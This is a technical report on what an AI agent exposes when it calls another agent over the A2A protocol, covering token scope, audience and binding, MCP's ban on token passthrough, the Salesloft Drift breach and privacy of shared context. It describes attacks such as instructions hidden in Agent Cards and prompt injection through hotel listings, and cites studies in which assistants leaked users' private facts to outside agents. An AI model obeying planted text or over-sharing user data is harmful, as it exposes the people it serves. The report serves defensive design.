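# What an AI agent exposes when it calls another agent: credentials, shared context and delegated authority

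## What happens when one AI agent calls another

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next. The model gets a goal in ordinary language, picks a step such as searching a mailbox or filling in a form, and uses the result to pick the next step, until it reaches the goal or stops without reaching it. The model's context is all the input it has at a given step, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps. An agent can act only through accounts and systems that somebody has connected to it. The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for.

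Agents also hand work to one another. A general office assistant has no fare data or hotel contracts, so it may pass a trip booking to a specialist agent run by another company. The agent that makes the request is the caller, and the agent that receives it is the callee. The caller can give the callee account credentials, facts about its user, and the right to call further agents. It also takes the callee's answer into its own context, which can influence what it does next.

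### Ana's trip

Ana has an office assistant, a software agent that her employer administers. It can read and write her calendar, read her mail and spend up to $5,000. She asks it to arrange a trip from 9 to 12 March for at most $1,200. The assistant calls a travel agent, which calls a hotel agent. Both are also programs, and outside companies run them.

The assistant has much more authority than the trip requires. It does not need Ana's old mail or the other $3,800 to book three nights away. Her employer's trust boundary separates components under one administrator's control from those outside it. The extra authority stays inside that boundary as long as the assistant does all the work itself, but the call to the travel agent crosses it.

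Some agent calls stay within one company. In *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, published by the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, Rachel Neriya Schifter describes how the cloud data company Eon put three specialist agents of its own assistant behind the same protocol that Ana's assistant uses. Eon built the agents at both ends, whereas Ana's employer has no say over how the travel company builds its agent, what it stores or whom it hires.

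### The Agent2Agent protocol

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is an open standard for calls of this kind. Google published it in April 2025 and soon donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Version 1.0 was released in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that took over the project that August, describes this version as the first stable specification. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still give 1.0.0 as the protocol version for a connector released on 2 November.

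Estimates of how widely companies use A2A depend on what is counted. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports the number of supporters, but supporting a standard takes little effort. Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) found that 5 of 22 AI firms were using it in November. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, from the directory APIs.io, listed 421 providers that publish the file A2A agents use to find each other, but only 258 of those files conformed to version 1.0.0. A2A is far from universal, but it is a good example because its specification is public and fairly exact about who sends what to whom.

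### One call, step by step

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* (version 1.0, from a contributor's copy stored in June 2026) describes an exchange between a client and a server. In Ana's case, the client is her assistant and the server is the travel agent.

The assistant first needs the travel agent's Agent Card, a small structured file that the agent's operator publishes at a standard path on its web domain. A caller can also get a card from a catalogue or from an administrator who enters it by hand. The card gives the agent's name and description, its skills with sample requests, the addresses where it accepts calls, and the ways a caller can prove its identity. The operator writes all of this about its own agent. Version 1.0 allows the operator to sign the card digitally but does not require it.

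Next the assistant needs a credential that the travel agent will accept. The card specifies the method, such as an API key (a fixed secret string) or a token from a login service, but the credential itself does not come through A2A. The assistant obtains it separately, through the process that method requires, and puts it in the headers of every request. Headers are the technical part of a web request, separate from the message text, so ordinary code can attach the credential and the language model that composes the message never needs to see it.

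Then the assistant sends a message made up of parts, each of which holds text, the bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. Ana's dates and budget go in these parts. The core data model has no field for a spending limit, so unless the two companies have agreed on an extension, "at most $1,200" is only text or a number that the travel agent's model may or may not follow. Each message also has a role, which is "user" for anything the client sends. The travel agent therefore receives the same label whether Ana typed the request or her assistant's model made it up.

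The travel agent can answer a simple question with a message. For anything longer, it creates a task, the protocol's unit of work, and gives it an identifier. The task starts as submitted, moves to working, and ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. It can also pause if the travel agent needs authorization, such as a credential or a human approval, or more information. The specification gives the example of a flight booking in which the agent stops to ask where the traveller wants to fly from and to. Ana's assistant can look up answers to questions like that in her calendar and mail, so nobody can tell from the first message how much the travel agent will eventually learn.

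A context identifier is a label that groups related tasks and messages into one conversation. It contains none of the conversation, but the callee may store the history under it and feed that history to its model later. If the assistant returns in April with the same identifier, the travel agent can then use what it learned in March. The callee may also delete old conversations on a schedule. The specification recommends that the callee document this schedule but does not set one.

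The result arrives as an artifact, made up of the same kinds of parts as a message. For Ana, that would be an itinerary and a price. To follow progress, her assistant can ask at intervals, hold a connection open, or give the travel agent a web address for posting updates. The last option is an exception to the rule about headers, because the caller gives the callee a secret by including in the request a credential that the travel agent must present when it posts. The specification recommends a unique, single-purpose token for each web address set up this way.

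Meanwhile, the travel agent has called the hotel agent, and that call has its own card, credential, message and task. Ana's assistant may never find out about this call, because A2A treats a called agent as opaque. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that the caller can't see the called agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The assistant sees the task state "working" whether one company is handling Ana's details or four are.

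### What the protocol leaves to its implementers

A2A defines how agents exchange messages but leaves most questions of authority to the agents' developers. The specification requires the called agent to authenticate every request and to limit each caller to the tasks it is allowed to see. The rules for what an authenticated caller may request are "implementation-specific". Production systems must encrypt the connection, which protects messages from eavesdroppers but not from the called agent, which has to read them to do the work.

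Ghumare adds in the second part of the guide that there is no standard registry of agents and no agreed meaning for the skills listed on a card. A caller that picks a travel agent because its card lists hotel bookings is relying on the operator's own description. At Eon, Schifter found that A2A also does not carry the identity of the person making the request. The travel agent can verify that a request comes from the assistant at Ana's company, but it has no standard way to tell whether Ana or a colleague made it, so builders would have to add their own.

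### Calling an agent and calling a tool

To read Ana's calendar, her assistant would typically use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects agents to tools and data, rather than A2A. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as the vertical layer, which connects an agent to its tools and databases, and A2A as the horizontal layer, which connects peer agents. One job can involve both, since the travel agent may well use MCP to query its own fare database while it works on the assistant's A2A task.

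When an assistant calls another agent, it hands over a goal, and that agent works out the steps, asks the assistant questions and may call other agents. A tool call is more limited because the assistant calls a particular function and fills in inputs that the tool's operator has defined, such as a start date and an end date.

Agents differ from tools in how much discretion they have. The assistant's software can check a tool call against a fixed form before sending it. It can also check the first message to a travel agent, but not the decisions that the travel agent then makes. Duration used to be another difference, but Metavert's *A2A Protocol (Agent-to-Agent Protocol)* reports that MCP's specification of 28 July 2026 added an extension for long-running work. Ownership and the use of a language model don't separate the two either, because an outside company can run a tool as easily as an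 agent, and a tool may have a language model behind it. Both tools and agents carry a risk because whatever they send back enters the caller's context.

### Tokens, and the servers that issue and accept them

A program that reads Ana's calendar normally holds an access token, a string of characters that stands for a limited permission, rather than her password. The resource server is the system that holds the calendar and accepts the token. The authorization server issues the token, usually after Ana or an administrator has agreed, and can usually revoke it. Many programs also keep a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that they exchange for new access tokens when old ones expire.

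A token's scope is the set of actions it permits, such as reading the calendar but not changing it. Its audience is the resource server or servers for which it is valid. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, while a sender-constrained token works only for a holder who can prove possession of a particular cryptographic key. OAuth 2.0 is the usual framework for issuing and using these tokens, and is one of the methods an Agent Card can name. A card that names OAuth 2.0 also lists where to request a token and which scopes are available.

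Two tokens are easy to confuse in Ana's case. The one in the header of the assistant's request has the travel agent as its audience. It gives the assistant access to the travel agent and should not work anywhere else. The token for Ana's calendar has the calendar as its audience. The travel agent may never need this token, because the assistant can read the calendar itself, send only the dates, and add the flights afterwards. The exposure changes a great deal if, for convenience, the travel agent writes to the calendar directly. Then either a token for Ana's data has to leave her employer's trust boundary, or the authorization server has to issue one to the travel company.

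### Four ways a callee can go bad

"Malicious callee" is a loose phrase, and it covers situations that call for quite different defences.

The callee may be malicious from the start. For example, someone may set up a travel agent to collect data or money and write it an attractive card. Ghumare takes two variants from a write-up by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one, the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so the work goes to the wrong place. In the other, the attacker hides instructions to the caller's model among the card's descriptions and sample requests. This second attack can do damage before any task exists, because the caller only has to read the card. Checking a signature exposes an altered card, but Ghumare points out that the caller must still decide whether to give work to the organisation that signed it.

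An intruder could also take over an honest travel company's agent in February. The domain, card, signature and the company's good record would all still be genuine, so every check that Ana's employer made in January would still succeed. The intruder would get whatever the agent had at that moment, including stored customer details, working tokens, and open conversations with callers who trust it.

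A callee can also do harm when nobody has broken into its systems. Suppose the travel agent reads a hotel listing containing planted text that its model mistakes for an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. The travel agent then misuses its own legitimate access, which its operator may not have expected. The hotel agent's reply could mislead the travel agent in the same way, and the travel agent's reply could mislead Ana's assistant.

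Finally, a thief may copy credentials from the travel company's storage without tampering with the agent. The agent keeps booking trips correctly, so checking its replies won't reveal the theft. If the credentials are bearer tokens, the thief can use them from anywhere, within the limits of their scope and audience, and the first signs are likely to appear in the resource servers' logs. Revoking the tokens may stop the thief, but cutting off the travel agent won't, because the thief already has copies.

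### What Ana's call exposes

- Credentials. These are any tokens that reach the travel agent, from the single-purpose one for posting updates to, in a careless design, one that opens her calendar.
- Context. The travel agent learns the dates and the budget, along with anything that the assistant adds when it answers questions, and may keep all of it.
- The caller's own permissions. The travel agent's reply goes to a model that can read Ana's mail and spend $5,000, even if the travel agent itself received no token for either.
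- Onward delegation. The hotel agent gets part of the task, and perhaps some authority with it, from a company that Ana's employer did not choose.
- Reachable systems. These are all the systems and data that a compromised travel agent could affect, directly or through what it holds.

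## Credentials: what a token lets its holder do

The harm a callee or a thief can do with a credential depends on what it permits, who can use it and how long it lasts. For example, Ana's assistant could give the travel agent access to her calendar so that it can add flight changes directly. The token might let a thief read every event for a year, or it might only let the travel company add events for ten minutes.

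### Five properties of a token

Five properties cover most of what matters about a reusable credential:

- Scope is what the token permits.
- Audience is where the token works.
- Lifetime is how long the token works before it expires.
- Binding is whether the token is tied to a key or is a bearer token.
- Renewability is whether the holder can get another token when this one expires, usually with a refresh token and without asking Ana again.

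All five appear in an example in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020), the internet standard also known as RFC 8707. A program gets permission to use a person's calendar and contacts, then asks for a token for the calendar alone. The token it receives has the scope "calendar", the calendar's address as its audience and a lifetime of 3,600 seconds. It is a bearer token, so it has no binding. It comes with a refresh token that still covers the whole original permission. The program then uses the refresh token to get a token for the contacts.

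A thief who copied only the access token could use the calendar for at most an hour. If the thief also had the refresh token and the program's own login at the authorization server, they could reach the contacts too and keep renewing their access. Checking the access token alone would not reveal this wider exposure.

A good value for one property doesn't make up for a bad value for another. If a token covers all of Ana's mail, its holder can copy a lot of it even if the token expires after five minutes.

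### A token for the travel agent and a token for the calendar

The travel agent has to read the token in the header of the assistant's request before admitting the assistant. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) point out in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that every server a program uses has to read the program's token in this way, and that a counterfeit, malicious or compromised server could try the tokens it receives at other servers.

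Suppose Ana's employer used one token for all its services. The assistant's first request would then give the travel company a working credential for all of them, including the calendar, which nobody had decided to share. If the travel agent is instead the token's only audience, a holder can only pose as the assistant to the travel agent. A malicious travel company gains almost nothing from that, because it already has the bookings. A thief who finds the token in the company's logs could still view or change Ana's trip.

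A token for the calendar itself lets the travel agent act on a third system. Any fault in the travel agent can then affect the calendar, and the calendar's checks won't reveal it, because the token is valid and the request is permitted whether the agent is looking for a free evening or copying the names of everyone Ana has met.

### Limiting where a token works

Under RFC 8707, a program that requests a token can name the server where the token will be used. The authorization server writes that server into the token as its audience. When a server receives a token, it checks the audience and refuses the token if its own name is missing. A server that receives a token restricted this way therefore can't use it anywhere else.

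Scope alone doesn't reliably limit where a token can be used, because a scope such as "read" usually describes an action, not a place. Campbell and colleagues also advise against giving one token several audiences. A client that requests two scopes at two servers is in effect requesting both scopes at both servers, and either server could then use the resulting bearer token at the other. Where one calendar provider serves many companies, they recommend an address that identifies the company, so that one company's token fails at another company's calendar.

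The restriction works only if the authorization server applies it and the calendar checks it. RFC 8707 recommends that authorization servers apply it but does not require them to. McGuinness, in a 2026 Internet-Draft (a working document for the body that publishes these standards), notes that some servers ignore the request and issue an unrestricted token. The program has no standard way to detect this. Fett and colleagues call audience restriction "prohibitively cumbersome" for many deployments. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login services, reports that many MCP implementations still neither name the target nor check it on arrival, although the protocol has required programs to name the target since June 2025.

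### Tying a token to a key

Audience restriction does not stop a thief from copying a calendar token and using it at the calendar. Preventing this requires binding the token to the client it was issued to. DPoP, which Fett and colleagues specify in RFC 9449, does this with signatures.

The travel agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private key to itself. When it asks for a calendar token, it attaches a short signed statement, called a proof, and the authorization server links the new token to the matching public key. The travel agent then signs a new proof for every request to the calendar, containing the request's type and destination address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The calendar checks the signature and confirms that the key is the one linked to the token.

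A thief who has only the token can't sign a proof. Stealing an old proof as well helps very little, because each proof is valid for only one type of request at one address, and the calendar should accept it only for a short time, preferably seconds or minutes. The calendar can also store the identifier of each proof it receives and reject repeats.

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705; Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) describes another method. Normally only the server presents a certificate when two programs set up an encrypted connection. With mutual TLS, the travel agent presents one too and proves it has the matching private key. The authorization server links the token to that certificate, and the calendar refuses the token on any connection that uses a different one.

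This method needs no signature on each request, but the calendar has to know in advance to ask for a certificate, because the token arrives only after the connection is set up. Replacing the certificate also makes existing tokens useless, so the travel agent has to get new ones.

Either method also makes casual sharing harder. The assistant can't forward its key-bound calendar token, because the travel agent doesn't have the key, and sending the key too would remove the protection that binding provides. The authorization server has to issue the travel agent its own token, which gives Ana or her employer a chance to decide what that token should permit.

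Neither method protects Ana from the travel agent itself. Fett and colleagues warn that DPoP's security is no longer guaranteed once an attacker can run code inside the program that holds the key. Special hardware can stop the attacker from copying the key, but the attacker can still have proofs signed as long as the program is online. The attacker could also prepare proofs with future dates and take them away to use later, unless the server requires each proof to include a fresh, unpredictable value that it supplies. The calendar also has to support DPoP, since a server that doesn't will probably accept the token as an ordinary bearer token.

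### Four ways to give the travel agent access to the calendar

Ana's employer has roughly four options. The first is to share the bearer token that the assistant already uses for her calendar.

| Option | What a thief gets by copying the travel company's stored tokens | What a travel agent compromised during the task can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own bearer token | Everything the assistant can do with the token, from anywhere, until it expires or somebody revokes it | The same | Almost none at the start |
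| A narrow, short-lived bearer token | A few permitted actions for a few minutes | The same few actions | The calendar must offer narrow scopes, and long jobs need repeated tokens |
| A sender-constrained token | Nothing, unless the thief also gets the key | Anything within the token's scope, for as long as the attacker controls the agent | The authorization server and the calendar must both support the binding |
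| No token | No access to the calendar | Ask for calendar data or changes, which the caller or broker can refuse | The caller or broker must handle and check every request |

These options can overlap. A sender-constrained token can also be narrow and short-lived, and it should be, because its binding protects only against copying.

For a single trip, the last option is best, because the assistant can easily handle the calendar itself. This becomes awkward if the travel agent has to watch the calendar for weeks and rebook whenever a meeting moves. A narrow token tied to the travel agent's key is then a reasonable second choice.

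Obot's *MCP Token Security*, a vendor's case for keeping tokens away from the programs that connect to tools, uses the sales software HubSpot as its example. A program with a HubSpot token can call HubSpot directly and bypass any logs and access rules that a company has put around its tools. An attacker who takes over the program also gets a working HubSpot credential. A credential broker is a service that stores tokens and makes requests for other programs, so those programs never see the tokens.

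The same reasoning applies to a callee, but a broker must also limit which requests it carries out, with rules as narrow as a good token's scope. If it carries out every calendar request the travel agent makes, a compromised travel agent has the same power as before, even though it holds no token for a thief to copy. The broker would then be a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. A broker also keeps many tokens in one place, so it must be well secured.

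### Why MCP forbids token passthrough

Suppose the travel company offers its booking service as an MCP tool, and the service needs to look at Ana's calendar. MCP forbids the easy solution, token passthrough, in which the assistant sends a calendar token to the service and the service forwards it to the calendar.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the revision of 28 July 2026, requires each server to check that a token was meant for that server and says that servers "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens". Programs that connect to a server must not send it tokens from anywhere except that server's own authorization server. WorkOS describes this revision as current in September 2026.

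Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), from the same revision, requires a server that calls another system to use a separate token issued by that system's authorization server. The server "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client".

A draft of Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes four risks of sharing or forwarding tokens. If one token opens several services, an attacker who compromises one of them can get into the others. Someone with a stolen token can extract data through a server that forwards tokens unchecked. The calendar may accept a forwarded token on the assumption that the booking service has already checked it. The calendar's log can also list a request from the booking service as coming from the assistant. According to Dissanayaka's *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (2026), the July revision turned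 lessons from failures of this kind into firm requirements.

Under the ban, the booking service can still access Ana's calendar if the calendar's authorization server has issued it a token for its own use. Token exchange, where an authorization server swaps one token for another, is one way to get it. The employer can give this separate token a narrower scope, revoke it without cutting off the assistant, and find the service's requests in the calendar's log.

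Some developers think the ban on token passthrough is too burdensome. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) argues that the ban doesn't fit the risks used to justify it, and cites a proposal, supported by sixteen developers, to let programs pass tokens directly. It also quotes a collaborator on the protocol who thought companies would struggle to add another layer of OAuth. As an alternative, it discusses validated passthrough, in which a server checks a token before forwarding it.

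This objection is fair inside one company, where the same administrator runs the tool and the system behind it and can connect their logs, but it is much weaker across a trust boundary. Even if the travel company checks Ana's token carefully, it still holds a token that her calendar accepts, and her employer can't inspect what happens to it next.

The rule also has limits. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the specification covers MCP connections over the web, not an A2A call between Ana's assistant and the travel agent. It builds on the standards for bearer tokens and RFC 8707 but not on DPoP or mutual TLS, so a server can follow it and still use bearer tokens that work for anyone who steals them.

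### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, thieves stole OAuth tokens from Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers, and used them to take data from many of its customers. Drift belonged to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. It held the tokens because customers had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. The thieves took the tokens from storage, not through a call from one agent to another.

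The intrusion started months earlier. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems during that time. The intruder later got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. According to CyberScoop, Salesloft did not explain how the intruder got into the GitHub account or the cloud environment, or why the tokens were there.

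*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's security teams, describes what happened next. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the thieves exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, including support cases, user records and sales records. They then searched it for secrets that might open other systems, such as passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Google said the attacks stopped at that point, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*.

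Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, but Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers", and The Hacker News reported in September that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. CyberScoop also reported in August that Google's incident response firm, Mandiant, had not yet seen anyone use the secrets from the stolen data.

Salesloft at first indicated that the breach affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Krebs on Security (2025) lists Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the other services for which the thieves had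 valid tokens.

Google revoked the email tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Google Workspace. Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace and, on 28 August, blocked Drift from connecting to its platform. SecurityWeek reports that the connection between Salesforce and Salesloft was working again on 7 September.

Token limits restricted the email thefts. Larsen and colleagues explain that the thieves could not reach any Workspace account that its owner had not connected to Drift, even within the same company. But limits on each token did much less to contain the theft as a whole, because Drift's storage held tokens for so many customers and services. A thief who has separate tokens for calendar, mail and sales can reach all three services, even if each token works for only one.

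The thieves also used the tokens directly, without having to go through Drift, so binding the tokens to a key the thieves couldn't reach should have made the stolen copies useless. Binding would have helped less if Drift had stored the keys next to the tokens.

A travel agent with thousands of corporate customers could easily accumulate a similar store. Ana's employer might share only one token with limited permissions and still be caught in a large breach, because thieves have good reason to attack a company that holds so many tokens.

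### Does a short lifetime make a shared token safe?

One argument for sharing a token is that it will soon expire. This argument holds if any misuse would happen after the token expired and nobody could renew it.

Short-lived tokens help when misuse comes late, as it often does. A thief may find a token in a log or a backup weeks after Ana's trip, but a ten-minute token will have expired by then. MCP's security page recommends short-lived tokens to limit the damage from leaks. But a callee that was malicious from the start, or that an intruder took over last month, can misuse the token as soon as it arrives. A travel agent that reads planted instructions halfway through the booking can misuse it too, because the token has to stay valid while the agent works. Ten minutes is long enough for a program to copy a calendar, and the Drift thieves had a tool that automated the theft for each organisation.

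Whether the token expires first depends on its lifetime. The July 2026 revision of MCP requires servers to refuse expired tokens, but it only recommends short lifetimes and doesn't specify a length. Long tasks push developers towards longer lifetimes. For example, a booking may wait two days for a manager's approval, and a ten-minute token would expire long before then.

In the Drift case, twelve days passed between the first known data theft and the revocation. A one-hour access token copied on 8 August would have stopped working within an hour. Google later advised setting session timeouts in Salesforce to limit how long a compromised session lasts. Google's account does not give the lifetimes of the stolen tokens, so it is hard to say how much of the theft shorter-lived tokens would have prevented.

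If the travel agent also gets a refresh token, the short lifetime of each access token hardly matters, because the agent can keep getting new ones. Several measures make a stolen refresh token less useful. MCP requires authorization servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for programs that have no login of their own, and DPoP ties those programs' refresh tokens to a key. A program with its own login must use it to renew. These measures help against an outsider who has a copy of the token, but they do little against an intruder who controls the travel agent and can renew as it would.

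Withholding the refresh token doesn't fully solve this either. A2A lets a called agent pause a task and ask for authorization, so a compromised travel agent can report that its token has expired and request another. If the assistant supplies one automatically, the travel agent keeps its access for as long as it keeps asking. An intruder who still has access to a company's token storage may not need to renew anything, because new tokens keep arriving there.

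Even if all three conditions hold, expiry ends the holder's access but doesn't undo earlier actions, such as copying events. A password in the copied data has its own lifetime, so the thief can go on using it after the calendar token expires, which is why the Drift thieves' search for secrets was so worrying. A short token lifetime is still worth having, because it has few drawbacks and makes old copies of the token useless. Scope matters more if the travel agent is already compromised. In ten minutes, the agent could copy Ana's whole calendar with a token that can read everything, but could only clutter it if the token is limited to adding events.

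## User context: what the called agent learns and keeps

Ana's employer could reveal a great deal about her to the travel agent without giving it a token, because the assistant can read her mail and calendar and put anything it finds there into a message. The travel company can keep the contents of that message for as long as it likes, whereas a token expires and somebody can usually revoke it sooner.

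### Disclosure, retention and inference

Discussions of agent privacy often run together three things that need different controls:

- Disclosure is what the assistant sends, such as Ana's dates or an answer to a question about her flight times.
- Retention is what the travel company keeps from the call after using it.
- Inference is what the company can work out by combining facts from several messages, calls or customers.

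The employer can check what a message discloses before it goes out, because the employer's own software sends it. It has no such check on what the travel company retains, because that data is on the travel company's computers. The travel company may also infer things from messages that are all proper. If Ana and four colleagues each book a trip to the same small town in the same week, the travel company can guess that their employer is planning something there, although each booking is unremarkable.

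### What A2A allows the travel agent to link

A2A is designed to link calls through a context identifier. Version 1.0 of the A2A Protocol specification encourages called agents to draw on earlier tasks with the same identifier, and it allows a message to list related tasks.

MuleSoft's documentation describes both features. In one example, a caller sends an old context identifier and asks what its favourite fruit and order number are, and the agent answers from the earlier turns. If a message lists tasks from a different conversation, the agent brings that conversation into the current one. If Ana's assistant kept her March and April trips under separate identifiers, a message about one trip that listed a task from the other would join them.

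Using a new identifier for each trip is still good practice, because it gives an honest travel agent no reason to feed the March conversation to its model in April. It doesn't make Ana anonymous, because the travel agent can identify the calling assistant and needs her name for the tickets.

The travel company decides what to store. Google Cloud's *Task*, a reference page for A2A's unit of work, describes a history field that holds the turns of a task. Pydantic's *fasta2a*, a software library for A2A agents, separates this task history from the conversation context, which it stores in whatever form suits the agent. Ana's assistant can request the task history, but A2A's core operations don't let it inspect the agent's stored context. The assistant can also request a history length of zero, which tells the travel agent not to send old messages back, but the company can still store them.

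None of A2A's eleven core operations deletes a task or a conversation. If the assistant asks for the March task in June and gets a "not found" error, the company may have purged the task or may be refusing access, because the specification recommends that servers not distinguish between the two. This prevents callers from probing for other customers' tasks, but the assistant can't use the error to confirm that the task was deleted. Even after a purge, the same facts could survive in the agent's stored context, a log, a backup or the hotel agent's files. Ana's employer can put a deletion date in a contract, but it can't use A2A to confirm that the company met it.

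### Conversation history and shared memory

A conversation's history holds what one caller and one agent told each other. A memory store can collect facts from many conversations, and several agents may read from and write to it. The travel company might let its flight, hotel and complaints agents share notes on customers, so that Ana only has to mention her food allergy once. But an agent could then retrieve a fact from her March trip when a colleague calls.

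*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with 265 workplace tasks in which agents serve several users. The researchers labelled each fact by whether the task calls for it and which users may see it. In one experiment, each user had an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers added a private memory for each agent and a store shared by all the agents.

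With memory, the share of needed facts that the agents gathered rose by 14 to 25 percentage points, depending on how strongly the researchers had told them to protect privacy. With the strongest instruction, the share of inappropriate facts that appeared in messages also fell, from 9.9% to 6.4%, but the agents were sending fewer messages because they could look things up in memory instead. Someone monitoring only the messages would have reported an improvement. When the researchers counted the memory too, the share of restricted facts exposed to the wrong user rose from a range of 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%.

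To keep callers' data separate, the travel company has to label every stored item with the caller it came from and check that label before its model sees the item. These results suggest that an instruction to the model isn't enough. The check has to cover summaries and cached answers as well as original messages. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a cached result can remain after an agent loses access to the result's source.

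A2A partly addresses this by limiting which tasks each caller can see. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that version 1.0 also lets a caller list its tasks, up to 100 per page, so a faulty check could expose many trips at once. The travel company has to build equivalent checks into its agent's own memory. If Ana and her colleagues all use one assistant with one login, even a correct check may not keep their trips apart, so their employer has to do that.

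### What the travel agent needs to know about Ana

Suppose Ana is going to meet the owners of a company her employer may buy, and she has mentioned in an email that she is recovering from knee surgery.

| Information | What the travel agent needs | What it learns from the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 9 to 12 March, and the times by which she must arrive and can leave | Whom she is meeting, when and where |
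| Mail | Only practical requirements, such as a seat with extra legroom | Her surgery, and anything else in the messages the assistant read |
| Budget | A rough price range, or nothing if the assistant compares the offers itself | The most she will pay |
| Reason for travel | Usually nothing | The possible purchase |

The budget is the least obvious entry. Telling a travel agent "at most $1,200" is natural and saves time, but it also lets a seller know how much it can charge. The assistant could instead ask for several offers and discard the expensive ones without revealing the limit. It could also withhold Ana's full name until booking, since the travel agent needs it to issue a ticket but not to search for flights.

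Forwarding the whole conversation saves the developer the work of selecting the relevant parts, and the travel agent may give better answers with more background. But the conversation may also contain secrets unrelated to travel, like the passwords that the Drift thieves looked for in support cases. Zhou and Zhang treat reading a record and sending it to an outside service as separate acts that need separate permission. Ana let her assistant read her mail, but that doesn't mean she agreed to let a travel company read it.

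### Two tests for a proper disclosure

The usual rule is data minimisation, which means sending only what the task needs. European data protection law and American health privacy rules contain versions of it. The company purchase is an easy case under this rule, because the travel agent doesn't need to know about it.

Contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, is a different test. It treats a flow of information as proper if it follows the norms of the setting in which the information was first shared. Whether it does depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns and what it says. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a medical appointment. An employee may properly mention it to the personnel department, but an assistant shouldn't reveal it to a colleague who asks when the employee is free.

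The tests can disagree. The travel agent might find a better hotel if it were told whose offices Ana was visiting, so a generous reading of "what the task needs" would include the name. Contextual integrity would exclude it, because Ana's manager told her about the purchase in confidence. A food allergy is an easier case, because travellers routinely tell airlines about allergies.

Contextual integrity is most useful where the norms are clear, but people don't always agree on them. When Gupta and colleagues asked human annotators to check their labels, the annotators agreed with 86.5% of the labels on whether a fact suited the task and 80.6% of those on who could see it. A model can't be expected to settle every case that people dispute, so somebody has to write down what Ana's employer wants.

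### When the need appears during the task

Halfway through the booking, the hotel may ask whether Ana can manage stairs. The answer matters, but nobody would have listed it in advance as a fact to send. To minimise what it shares, the calling agent therefore has to judge each question as it comes, and often its only evidence that the travel agent needs a fact is the travel agent's claim that it does.

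*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested how assistants handle such questions. An assistant with access to a fictional user's mail, calendar and records planned a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package with an outside agent. The outside agent made 611 attempts to obtain private facts, each with a plausible reason. An attempt counted as successful if the private detail appeared in the assistant's messages. In travel planning, the success rate ranged from 28% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The seven models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures don't describe the newest assistants.

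The assistants often failed by answering in too much detail. In the insurance and real estate tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed 91% to 94% of the facts that it should have shared only in general form. It also disclosed 78% to 83% of the related facts that it should have withheld, and 58% to 72% of the facts unrelated to the task. In the hotel example, the assistant should say that Ana needs a room without stairs. If it only decides whether her mobility is relevant, it will probably conclude that it is and mention the surgery.

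More capable planners tended to leak more, but a model can evidently plan well without leaking as often as GPT-5 did. In the travel tests, GPT-5 completed 96.6% of the required parts of a plan and leaked in 89% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 95.2% and leaked in 56%.

The rule still works in this case if the employer decides beforehand how much detail the assistant may give about each kind of fact, and the assistant asks Ana about anything those decisions don't cover. But these questions interrupt Ana, who wanted an assistant in order to avoid interruptions.

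### When harmless facts reveal something together

Ana's home region, her allergy, her need for a room without stairs, her price range and the dates she can't travel are each fairly harmless, but together they may describe only one person. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that its defence has this problem, because it makes each fact more general but doesn't calculate what the facts reveal in combination. The paper argues that general facts identify people less well than exact ones, and that a fixed list of permitted fields limits how many facts the called agent can collect. Both points are right, but neither guarantees that Ana can't be identified.

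Ana's assistant could keep a record of everything it has told the travel company and check each new answer against it. This would catch revealing combinations of facts within Ana's own calls. It wouldn't show that the five colleagues were travelling to the same town unless their assistants shared a record, and it couldn't account for what other customers or data sellers have told the company. Minimisation gives the recipient less to draw inferences from, but the sender can't calculate what the recipient can still infer.

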